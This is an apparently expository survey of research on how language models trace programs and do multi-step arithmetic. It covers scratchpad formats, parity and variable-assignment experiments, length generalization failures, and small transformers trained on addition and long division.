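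For each step, Code World Model writes the type of event (a call, a line, a return or an error), the local variables, and the line about to run, with special tokens between the parts. Two dots stand for a value that hasn't changed. In the doubling function above, the state after the first `n -= 1` would be `{"x": "..", "n": "1"}`. The dots save a lot of text when a variable holds a long list, but the model has to look back through the trace to find that variable's current value.

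On CruxEval, the model got 66.6% of outputs right when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote the full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reasoning in ordinary language took 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. It had been less accurate than the trace, 83.3% to 87.3%, before the final stage of training, in which the model practised reasoning in its own words through reinforcement learning.

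In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that strings accounted for 73% of the model's wrong answers on CruxEval but only 46% of all outputs. Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer. The characters `-.` form one token on their own, but that token doesn't appear when the tokenizer splits `a-.-.b`, so the model has trouble finding the separator in the string.

Rahmani then tested longer runs, using programs that shuffle the values of five variables, with one shuffle on each line. These programs have no loops, so the lines run in the order they appear in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model wrote down the wrong line and then executed it. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 lines, which implies that the model updated the variables correctly on about 99.9% of lines. The lines look very similar,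 so the model may have lost its place, as T5 did when Qian and colleagues had it copy a number made of one repeated digit.

A model can also save text by skipping steps. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow the commands of a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a running program. A command can tell the model to skip over a function call or go straight to a chosen line, and the model predicts the variables there. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state with more than 90% accuracy for the main commands. But when a model skips steps, it must do some of the work without writing it down, which a scratchpad is meant to avoid. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues let a model jump up to ten lines at a time, it needed an average of 2.9 steps per function instead of 8.3, but its accuracy on CruxEval fell from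 73.3% to 60.8%.

### Does tracing help a model write code?

Training a model to trace programs did not make it better at writing them. Nye and colleagues had their best tracing model write 80 programs for each MBPP task and counted the task as solved if any of them passed all three tests. It solved 54% of the tasks, while the original model had solved 62%. The researchers concluded that training on traces had not completely disrupted the model's other abilities.

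Mixing traces with other training data seems to avoid the loss but bring little gain. In a trial for *CWM* with 8-billion-parameter models, adding traces raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

Tracing has been more useful for checking code a model has already written. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite interpreter traces as plain English explanations, then trained other models on them. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 48.5% to 75.5% on CruxEval. After further training, the models wrote several solutions to a programming problem, predicted what each would print on the sample tests, and submitted the one they predicted would pass the most. Choosing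 this way raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026) also treats traces as training data, and describes a set of 1.3 million programs with traces in 14 programming languages. Each trace records 15 to 25 chosen points in the program instead of every line. The prompt that generates the test inputs specifies traces of 10,000 to 15,000 characters to keep them predictable.

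### Longer runs in current models

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compares models' predictions for short and long runs of the same code. The benchmark has 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, and the models can't run code or use other tools. In one case, a loop runs 5 times for the shorter input and 1,002 times for the longer one. When reasoning at length, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs for shorter runs and 77.0% for longer ones. With reasoning set to the minimum, it predicted 46.2% and 32.9%.

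Longer inputs also change which branches a program takes and how large its numbers become, so length may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers asked for the values of some variables partway through the longer run, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 65.5% of the time. It scored higher on the final output, so it may have found some outputs without following every step, although the two questions also differ in format. The hardest cases were 30 runs of a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The best model correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about them, and none of the 60 that asked for the values of variables.

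## Anil et al. on parity and variable assignment

A longer addition problem needs a much longer scratchpad, and a longer run of a program often produces larger numbers, so a model may fail on either for several reasons. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) used two tasks in which each step is equally simple regardless of the number of steps. The model receives a starting state and a list of changes to it, and must give the final state. They define the length of a problem as the number of changes.

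### The two tasks and their scratchpads

In the parity task, the answer is 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. Someone reading from left to right only has to remember the parity so far. Each 1 flips it and each 0 leaves it alone. The scratchpad lists this running parity, as in an example from Anil and colleagues:

| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
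|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last entry, 0, is the answer. Each step has only four possible cases (two parities times two bits), compared with 200 in long addition. The scratchpad has one token per bit, so a 40-bit string needs 40 tokens, which fit within the context window.

However, the parity scratchpad doesn't repeat the input, so the model has to find the right bit in the original string of ones and zeros. In the addition format of Nye and colleagues, the two digits needed next are always at the ends of the numbers in the line above.

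In the variable assignment task, the input is a short Python program in which each line sets a variable to True or False, and the model predicts the value printed at the end. The scratchpad copies out the program and adds a comment after each line with the variable's new value. Here is a simplified example:

| Line copied from the program | Comment added |
|---|---|
| `a = True` | `# a is True` |
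| `b = False` | `# b is False` |
| `b = a or b` | `# b is True` |
| `a = not a` | `# a is False` |
| `a = a or b` | `# a is True` |
| `print(a)` | None; the answer is True |

Anil and colleagues generated two sets of programs. The chain-like set has two or three variables per program, and almost every line affects the answer. The diverse set has four to ten variables and more kinds of operation, such as assignments that happen only if another variable is true.

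### Larger models failed in the same way

The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models, which are decoder-only transformers that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. They began with direct prediction, using models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For parity, the training lengths are 10 to 21 bits in the main text but 3 to 20 in the appendix. Both give test lengths of up to 40. For variable assignment, the researchers trained the models on chain-like programs with 3 to 8 operations and tested them on programs with up to 19. They used a million bit strings and 1.5 million programs, and continued training until accuracy on new problems of the training lengths stopped changing.

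Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect on problems of the lengths used in training, but it fell rapidly on longer ones. The largest model, with about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest, failed in the same way.

For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a 422-million-parameter model on programs with shuffled lines. This model could not follow the program and could only pick up rough clues, such as that many `or` lines make True more likely. On longer programs, the models trained on intact programs did about as well, so they apparently gained little or nothing from the order of the lines.

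Much newer models are still unreliable at predicting parity directly. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the answer alone, without fine-tuning it. The model was right on every string of up to four bits, but it answered 1 for 11000, which has two ones, so its parity is 0. Sato measures the largest size at which a model makes no mistakes, so a single error among the 32 five-bit strings sets the score at four. The score doesn't show how often the model fails on longer strings.

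### Counting the ones

A model can get the parity of short strings right without going through them bit by bit. To find out how the models were getting their answers, Anil and colleagues made every string 30 bits long and varied only the number of ones. The training strings had 10 to 20 ones, and the test strings had 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and no better than guessing outside it. Since all the strings had the same length, unfamiliar positions could not have caused the failures.

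Outside the range, accuracy at a given number of ones was often close to 0% or 100%. Every string with 21 ones has odd parity and every string with 22 has even parity, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets all of one group right and all of the other wrong. Anil and colleagues found that the models tended to answer with whichever digit was clearly more common in the string.

Anil et al. concluded that the models count the ones and then convert the count into an answer. Attention makes counting easy, because averaging the bits of a 30-bit string gives the number of ones divided by 30. The rest of the network then has to learn which counts are odd, and it can learn them one at a time, so knowing the answers for 19 and 20 doesn't help with 21. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) likewise attributes transformers'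 failure at parity to adding up the bits and taking the remainder after division by 2, which fails for sums they have not seen.

In the main experiment, where string length varied, strings with many ones were extremely rare in training. If each length from 10 to 21 bits was equally common, only about one of the million training strings had 20 or more ones. A 40-bit string has 20 ones on average, so a model that relied on a table of counts would have had almost no training data for about half of the 40-bit strings.

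The models took a similar approach to variable assignment. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 255 million parameters on diverse programs of up to 16 lines and tested it on programs of up to 32. They measured each program's depth, the longest chain of assignments leading to the printed variable. A 20-line program can have a depth of three if most of its lines concern other variables. Accuracy depended mainly on depth rather than on the number of lines, and the model handled unusually long programs well if their depth was within the training range. During training, it learned shallow programs first. This is consistent with the model working out many lines in parallel and resolving one more link of the chain at a time. A network with a fixed number of layers can't continue this process indefinitely.

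### Equal on short strings, different on long ones

Counting ones and updating a running parity give the same answers on every training string, so accuracy at those lengths can't show which method a model has learned. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and two batch sizes (how many examples each step uses). All six versions reached roughly the same loss at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer strings varied widely and was best at the highest learning rates that kept training stable.

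Researchers can't choose between models for parity and variable assignment by testing them on familiar data. That works in many other tasks because the model that does better on familiar data usually does better on other data too.

Testing on the longer problems themselves can also mislead if the measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct output. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that gives one of two answers, always with the same confidence c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, the logarithm of its perplexity is

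−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 70% of the time but always 99% confident has an average log loss of 1.39. A model that always gives both answers a probability of one half has a lower loss, 0.69, even though its predictions carry no information about the answer. Veličković and colleagues followed a parity model through training and found that changes in the distribution of problems were a key reason perplexity favored the wrong version of the model.

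Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) also find that training choices matter, in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*. They trained 400-million-parameter transformers on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on finding information in texts two to four times as long. Accuracy rose and then fell as training went on. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights slightly, made the decline start earlier. Without it, the best score was 55% higher and came later, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half of that peak.

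Vasylenko and colleagues greatly reduced the decline by applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, at a suitable point in each layer. Anil and colleagues used no dropout in their parity experiments, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. The benefit also may not carry over to parity, because finding a fact in a long text is a different task from following an algorithm.

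### Why the scratchpad did not cure the failure

With a scratchpad, the model doesn't need to count, because the text already contains the previous parity. Yet on both tasks, models fine-tuned on scratchpads also did very well at the training lengths and badly beyond them. Nye and colleagues had reported some success with nine- and ten-digit sums after training on up to eight digits, but the parity test used lengths up to about twice those in training.

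Anil and colleagues used parity to study why models fail on longer problems. One possible cause was the position encoding. LaMDA adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on how far apart the two tokens are. When the model is about to write the next parity for an n-bit string, the bit it needs is always n tokens back. For a 40-bit string, even the first step requires looking back 40 tokens, which a model trained on strings of up to 21 bits has never had to do. Another possible cause was the end-of-text token, which models often produce too early on long problems.

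To remove both differences, the researchers added dummy tokens before and after the bits, and the same numbers of dummy tokens before and after the running parities. Two short strings padded to eight tokens would look like this:

| String | Padded input | Padded scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 10110 | `- - 1 0 1 1 0 -` | `- - 1 1 0 1 1 -` |
| 011 | `- 0 1 1 - - - -` | `- 0 1 0 - - - -` |

The total is the same for every string, so each parity comes at the same distance from its bit and the text always ends at the same point. This helped, but the models still made many errors on longer strings.

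The researchers then measured accuracy at each step of the scratchpad. If the model had learned the procedure for the first 20 steps or so, it should have begun a 40-bit string correctly and gone wrong later. Instead, even the early steps were inaccurate when the string was too long. Anil and colleagues took this to mean that attention was not picking out the right part of the input.

The last experiment tested this by hiding distractor tokens, the tokens that the current step doesn't need. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0. To write the next parity, it needs only the fourth bit and the last parity. Anil and colleagues trained four models, each with a different part of the text hidden:

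| Tokens hidden | Input the model sees | Scratchpad the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | `1 1 0 1 1` | `1 0 0` |
| Unneeded parities | `1 1 0 1 1` | `x x 0` |
| Unneeded input bits | `x x x 1 x` | `1 0 0` |
| Both | `x x x 1 x` | `x x 0` |

With both kinds hidden, length generalization was perfect. Hiding the unneeded input bits helped more than hiding the unneeded parities.

Hiding the other bits shows the model which one to use, so it only has to combine two visible bits. The models could evidently do that at every length tested, but they had not learned how to find the next bit. Hiding the others doesn't solve that problem, because whoever hides them has to know the algorithm already.

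Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, reached a similar conclusion with three other small language models, which they fine-tuned on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 60. With the same scratchpad format, the model they examined most closely did barely better on longer strings than it did when predicting the answer directly. When they mapped which tokens influenced each output on a 40-bit string, they found that the model used the right bit up to the 20th step, after which the pattern became scrambled. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, the early steps failed too, perhaps because the models encode positions differently.

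Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models pretrained on ordinary text learn to look for tokens by content. For instance, a model can work out whom "him" refers to by looking for a suitable person anywhere in the text. But only its position distinguishes the 23rd bit of a string from other bits of the same value. Both Ebrahimi and colleagues and *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* later got models to handle longer parity problems by changing the format.

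The same difficulty appears in addition. In one version of their detailed addition prompt, Zhou and colleagues had Codex pick out the digit at the correct position instead of copying the remaining digits each time and taking the last one. Accuracy was considerably lower than with the full prompt, even though copying was the full prompt's main source of errors.

### Why more tokens could distract a model

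The way attention calculates its weights gives one possible reason. It raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. Suppose the needed token's score is higher than every other token's by the same amount g. Among n tokens, its weight is

eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1).

With g = 4, the needed token gets 74% of the weight among 20 tokens but 58% among 40. The rest goes to tokens that should not count. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, prove that simple transformers can handle longer inputs on a task of this general kind, listing the tokens that don't appear in the input, but that their performance declines as attention spreads out. The weight in the formula declines gradually, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole failure on parity.

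Extra length can reduce accuracy even when distractors are hidden. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two open models with seven to eight billion parameters on problems padded with up to 30,000 blank spaces. Accuracy fell by at least 7% on every task, and by 48% in the worst case. These texts were hundreds of times longer than the parity problems, where the dummy tokens did no apparent harm once the distractors were gone.

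### How independent errors would add up

A common explanation for failures on long problems is that small errors accumulate. For parity, we can calculate exactly what effect this would have.

Let the per-step accuracy p be the chance that a step is right given the parity written before it. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the chance that all t steps are right is pᵗ. With p = 0.99 and t = 40, this chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

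The final parity can be right even if some steps are wrong, because a second error flips the parity back. Let qₜ be the chance that the parity after step t is correct. This happens if the previous parity was correct and the step is right, or if the previous parity was wrong and the step is wrong too:

qₜ = p·qₜ₋₁ + (1 − p)(1 − qₜ₋₁)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

qₜ − ½ = (2p − 1)(qₜ₋₁ − ½).

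So each step multiplies the distance from ½ by 2p − 1. The parity before the first bit is 0 and certainly correct, so q₀ = 1 and

qₜ = ½ + ½(2p − 1)ᵗ.

For p = 0.99 and t = 40, this is ½ + ½ × 0.98⁴⁰, or about 72%.

| Steps | All steps right | Final parity right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 20 | 82% | 83% |
| 40 | 67% | 72% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |

Both columns decline smoothly, with no sudden drop at the longest training length. In the fine-tuned models, however, Anil and colleagues saw the error rate per step jump when the strings became longer than those in training. A model that gets 99% of its 21-step traces completely right has a per-step accuracy of about 99.95%, so it should get 98% of 40-step traces right if that accuracy holds. Accumulated errors also can't explain mistakes in the first few steps.

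Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how much small gains in per-step accuracy matter. If a model's accuracy per step is p, they calculate its chance of completing t steps without error as pᵗ. This chance falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. They call the formula's assumptions of constant accuracy and independent errors illustrative, and their own experiment contradicts them. When models kept a running total over many turns, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, so the errors were not independent, at least in models that answered without reasoning first.

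Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, give a different argument against accumulated error. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can occur, and the model got each one right on its own. It still failed on long expressions, even with worked examples in the prompt. They conclude that the model had not learned the algorithm from the examples. However, perfect accuracy on separate calculations doesn't guarantee the same accuracy within a long text, where the model also has to find the right numbers, as the parity experiments show.

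### Worked examples in the prompt

The main exception to these failures came from few-shot prompting with a scratchpad. Anil and colleagues rated six combinations of methods across the two tasks:

| Method | Training lengths | Longer problems | Better with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Few-shot prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
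| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Few-shot prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on some tasks | Yes |

For methods without fine-tuning, "training lengths" means the lengths of the examples in the prompt.

Anil et al. used a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model and rewrote parity as a story about a coin. Each bit became a sentence about a different person, such as "Then Ward flips" for a 1 or "Then Ward doesn't flip" for a 0. The worked solutions had one sentence per person, stating whether the coin was now heads or tails. After seeing a few examples with three or four flips, the model could write a correct 20-step solution, and its accuracy at that length was still well above guessing.

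The coin-flip task comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), where the examples in the prompt had two flips and the tests had up to four. The worked solutions give the number of flips and then whether it is even. Stechly and colleagues later used that prompt with GPT-4-Turbo on longer problems. The model made no mistakes up to four steps, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 steps.

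GPT-4-Turbo may not have learned much from the examples. Across all lengths, it got 98.9% of problems right with correct worked examples, 96.8% with incorrect ones, and 95.7% with no examples, only an instruction to think step by step. With no examples and no written reasoning, it got 56.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from getting the model to write out a procedure it had already learned.

The prompt's wording also matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues gave Codex two examples of the original parity scratchpad, with bare bits and no story. Accuracy fell to chance on lists of about five bits, even though the examples had up to eight. With a much more detailed prompt, accuracy was 95% on 20-bit lists and about 80% on lists of up to 30 bits.

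In the coin story, each flip has its own name and number, and the solution repeats both. The model can find the next flip by matching these labels instead of tracking its position in a row of identical bits. This may partly explain why the prompt worked on longer problems, though Anil and colleagues attribute the result to the model's ability to extend a template from its prompt.

They then combined the methods by fine-tuning the model on problems each paired with worked examples. On the coin task, this raised accuracy on both short and long problems, and the error rate per step stayed roughly constant through the solution, as the formula for independent errors assumes. Fine-tuning on the same task without worked examples helped on shorter problems but made the model worse on the longest ones than before fine-tuning.

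Including the examples made little difference on variable assignment, and both fine-tuned models failed on longer programs. Anil and colleagues suggest that few-shot fine-tuning preserves a skill the pretrained model already has. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA could follow coin flips fairly well but could not follow Boolean programs. It therefore had to learn to follow the programs from the training data, and the method it learned worked only at the training lengths.

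As a check, they rewrote the coin task in an artificial style that the pretrained model handled poorly. Few-shot fine-tuning failed on longer problems here too, as they had predicted. But they tried only one alternative style, and the new wording may also have made it harder for the model to find the right flip at each step.

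## Small transformers trained from scratch

Anil and colleagues used pretrained models, so it is hard to separate what the models learned from scratchpad training from what they already knew, such as how to follow coin flips. A model that starts from random weights learns only from its training examples. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton used such models in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* to test how much the format of the examples matters. Their main model, NanoGPT, has six layers and 10.6 million parameters and reads one character at a time.

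### One sum in four formats

The researchers taught NanoGPT to add numbers of up to three digits. The plain format is ordinary notation, such as `147+255=402`. The reversed format puts the last digit of the answer first and has a dollar sign at each end of the example, as in `$147+255=204$`.

The simplified scratchpad lists the answer digit (A) and the carry (C) for each column, starting from the right:

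```
A->2 , C->1
A->0 , C->1
A->4 , C->0.
402
```

The detailed scratchpad resembles the format of Nye and colleagues, but it also counts the digits and writes out each column's calculation. It starts by listing the digits of each number and stating how many there are, as in `[1,4,7] has 3 digits.` Each row of this table gives the contents of one of the lines that follow:

| Digits still to add | Answer so far | Carry | Calculation | New digit | New carry |
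|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 and 2, 5, 5 | none | 0 | 7 + 5 + 0 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| none | 4, 0, 2 | 0 | none | none | none |

The model then copies out the answer.

In the plain format, the model has to write the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on every column, as in 999 + 1. With a reversed answer, each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry. The reversed format doesn't show the carry, but the model can work it out from the previous column alone. The two digits being added there determine the carry unless they add up to 9, in which case the answer digit is 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there isn't. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the model has just written 0, so it must carry 1 into the hundreds.

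To see what the models rely on, the researchers replaced the first two digits of an answer with wrong ones and had the model write the third. With reversed answers, the third digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, as one would expect if the model adds the column itself and takes only the carry from the earlier text. With plain answers, the third digit was right only 50% of the time, even though it is the units digit and depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

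### Fewer examples, more tokens

| Format | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not reached; about 87% with 10,000 | 13 | 5 |
| Reversed | More than 4,000 | 15 | 6 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 41 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 258 |

These figures count distinct examples, each of which the model saw many times. More detailed formats need fewer examples but more total text. A thousand detailed examples contain 281,000 tokens and 2,000 simplified ones contain 128,000, while 5,000 reversed examples contain only 75,000. The reversed format also takes far less computation to use, since the model writes 6 tokens per sum instead of the 258 in the detailed format. Its answer digits record the calculation's progress, as a scratchpad would, with almost no extra length. This works because addition passes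 so little information from one column to the next. Reversing the answer helped much less with multiplication.

Part of the gap between plain and reversed answers comes from the dollar signs. When the researchers added them to the plain format, accuracy with 10,000 examples rose from 88.2% to 97.8%. The plain format still needed more examples than the reversed one and was less accurate.

The advantage of the other three formats over the plain format grows with the length of the numbers. As the maximum length rose from five to seven to ten digits, the plain format needed more examples, while the others needed about the same number. Once a model could add numbers of a given length in one of these formats, teaching it to add numbers one digit longer took between 1,000 and 5,000 examples.

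### How much to ask of one step

A scratchpad's designer has to decide how much work each step should involve. The researchers compared two detailed scratchpads for subtraction. The first subtracts column by column and deals with the sign at the end. For 147 − 255, the columns give 2, then 9 with a borrow, then −2, and the last step is −200 + 92 = −108. The second compares the numbers first, as students learn to do. Because 147 is smaller than 255, it rewrites the problem as −(255 − 147) and then subtracts by columns.

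The version that compares the numbers first did much worse. It usually got the columns right but misjudged which number was larger. A column involves two digits and a borrow, but the comparison may involve all six digits, and the format doesn't break it into intermediate steps.

Scratchpads for sines and square roots brought little improvement for a similar reason. The steps followed standard approximation methods, but a single step could require dividing or raising a number to a high power, which may be as hard as the original problem.

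For models that already know ordinary notation, the choice of format has other effects. The researchers fine-tuned Davinci, the largest of three versions of GPT-3 they tried, on 1,000 examples in each format:

| Operation | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

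They suggest that the reversed and simplified formats hurt subtraction because GPT-3 had to unlearn the usual way of writing it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detailed format is just as unfamiliar and did best.

The researchers also tested whether the steps have to be correct. They replaced the digits, the carries or both in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers correct. NanoGPT needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. It can evidently learn to ignore the steps and calculate the answer from the original numbers, so a correct answer after a scratchpad doesn't prove the model used it.

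### Missing lengths and longer numbers

NanoGPT generalized across some gaps in its training data. With reversed answers, it still added almost perfectly when half of all numbers up to three digits were missing from training. When the digit 5 never appeared in the units place, it still correctly answered 66% of the sums with a 5 there. But when the researchers trained it only on one- and three-digit numbers, it could not add two-digit numbers at all. As with the letter strings of Zhao and colleagues, the model failed on an unfamiliar length even though it had trained on longer examples.

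The models also failed on numbers longer than those they were trained on. A model trained on plain sums of up to seven digits failed at eight, and one trained on ten-digit binary numbers failed at eleven.

The detailed scratchpad did not help, but it shows where the calculation fails. After training on sums of up to three digits, the model tried 8465 + 3541. It listed the digits as 8, 4, 6 and 3, 5, 1, wrote that each number had three digits, and correctly added 846 and 351. When the researchers supplied the right lists, it dropped a digit from each number on the next line. When they supplied every step and left only the answer to copy out, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006. The model could add the columns but kept shortening the numbers to lengths it had seen in training, much as the T5 model of Qian and colleagues stopped after five columns.

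### Division and multiplication in steps

Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained models of about the same size on all four basic operations. The models have 10.6 million parameters, excluding the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Kasliwal trained them first on Wikipedia text and then on arithmetic with scratchpads, and reports that models with almost no language training got at most 2% of problems right. Language training is not always necessary, since NanoGPT learned addition perfectly without it, but it may have mattered here because the arithmetic training in that comparison was short.

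The original scratchpad for division had the model guess large multiples of the divisor, and one of the models got 1 of 25 test problems right. Kasliwal replaced it with long division, which finds one digit of the answer at a time. For 1472 ÷ 4, the steps are:

| Number to divide | Next digit of the answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3, since 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 |
| 27 (bring down the 7) | 6, since 4 × 6 = 24 | 3 |
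| 32 (bring down the 2) | 8, since 4 × 8 = 32 | 0 |

With this format, the same type of model got 14 of the 25 problems right. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material, but an earlier attempt at training in stages with the old format had not helped. On a larger test, the model solved 260 of 300 problems with a single-digit divisor (86.7%) but only 66 of 700 with a two-digit divisor (9.4%).

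The size of the steps may account for much of this difference. In each step, the model combines the divisor, the last remainder and the next digit. The remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so a divisor d allows 10d combinations. The divisors from 2 to 9 give 440 combinations in total, and those from 10 to 99 give 49,050. With a two-digit divisor, the model also has to work out, for example, how many times 43 goes into 301 without any written working.

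For multiplication, the scratchpad splits both numbers by place value, multiplies every pair of parts, and adds up all the results in one line. This is what a model wrote for 983 × 43:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 900 × 40 | 36,000 |
| 900 × 3 | 2,700 |
| 80 × 40 | 3,200 |
| 80 × 3 | 240 |
| 3 × 40 | 120 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Sum of all six | 43,992 |

The six products are right, but their sum is 42,269. The model has to write the total's leading digit first, so it must add six numbers in a single forward pass. Kasliwal reports that this was the main type of error in the traces he read, but does not say how many there were. The model's accuracy on multiplication was 11.2%.

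He proposes adding the products two at a time but did not test this. The first sum would be 36,000 + 2,700. His addition problems had at most three digits, so the multiplication examples would also have to teach these longer sums.

A format with running totals has worked elsewhere. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter model to multiply one number by each digit of the other and update a total after each product. For 983 × 43, this takes two products, 2,949 and 39,320, and one addition. They also wrote all numbers with their digits reversed, so that carries were easy to follow. Their model eventually multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers almost perfectly, though it had no other operations to learn.

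### Addition from three digits to four

Kasliwal's models reached 99% accuracy on sums of up to three digits, but got none of 486 four-digit sums right. The high scores for addition and division come from different points in the training of one model:

| Training steps | Addition, up to three digits | Addition, four digits | Division, single-digit divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.4% | 0% | 86.7% |
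| 50,000 | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |

Between these points, training reached the end of the data and restarted from the beginning, where the examples covered only addition and subtraction. The model then lost its ability to divide.

The tokenizer makes the failure at four digits harder to interpret. It treats many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens but splits four-digit numbers irregularly, so longer sums look unlike anything in training. That may have made the failure worse, but NanoGPT, which used single characters as tokens, also failed at four digits. Kasliwal trained each model only once, so we can't tell how much the results depend on the random starting weights. He also sampled each token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. This adds errors to long traces, but it can't explain why accuracy falls from 99% on three-digit sums to zero on four-digit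 sums.

### One failure behind another

A model that scores zero may have several separate problems. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) looked for them by fixing one at a time. He trained tiny transformers, without scratchpads, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include all 200 possible column additions, so missing basic facts can't explain a model's failure on three-digit numbers.

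The first obstacle was the layout of the sums. A one-layer model got 92% right in their usual form, such as `49+07=056`, but less than 0.1% when the same sums had extra zeros, as in `049+007=0056`. Adding sums in the wider layout to the training data raised the second figure to 44%.

The model still got almost no true three-digit sums right. In sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, depending on the carry, and the model had learned to treat that digit as a signal for the carry. After Shintani added examples that contradicted this rule, the model got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of sum, but got the whole answer right in less than 5%.

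In most of the remaining errors, the model failed to combine the right lower digits with the right upper ones. Training on examples of these combinations raised accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% for a control model given the same amount of extra data. When a slightly larger model got the top two digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens digit. Further examples aimed at that error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a four-digit answer, from 66.4% to 82.2%.

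These stages describe the order of the repairs, not the order in which the model learns. The final accuracy also depends on examples that Shintani chose to correct particular errors, so it doesn't measure how well the model generalizes on its own. But the experiment helps explain why learning every column addition is not enough. The model also has to identify which digits belong together when the layout changes, and its training data didn't require it to learn that.

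### Learning from a longer, related task

One way to extend the range is to train the model on longer examples of a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer transformers on addition of up to 16 digits, with all numbers reversed, together with related tasks of up to 32 digits. In one experiment, the related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking the columns that receive a carry. For 147 + 255, they look like this:

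| Task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add without carrying | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Mark the incoming carries | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full addition | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. Some models also trained on the related tasks could add numbers of nearly 32 digits. In this experiment, the model had practiced both parts of the answer at the longer length and only had to combine them. Training on subtraction of up to 32 digits also helped, although it teaches those parts less directly.

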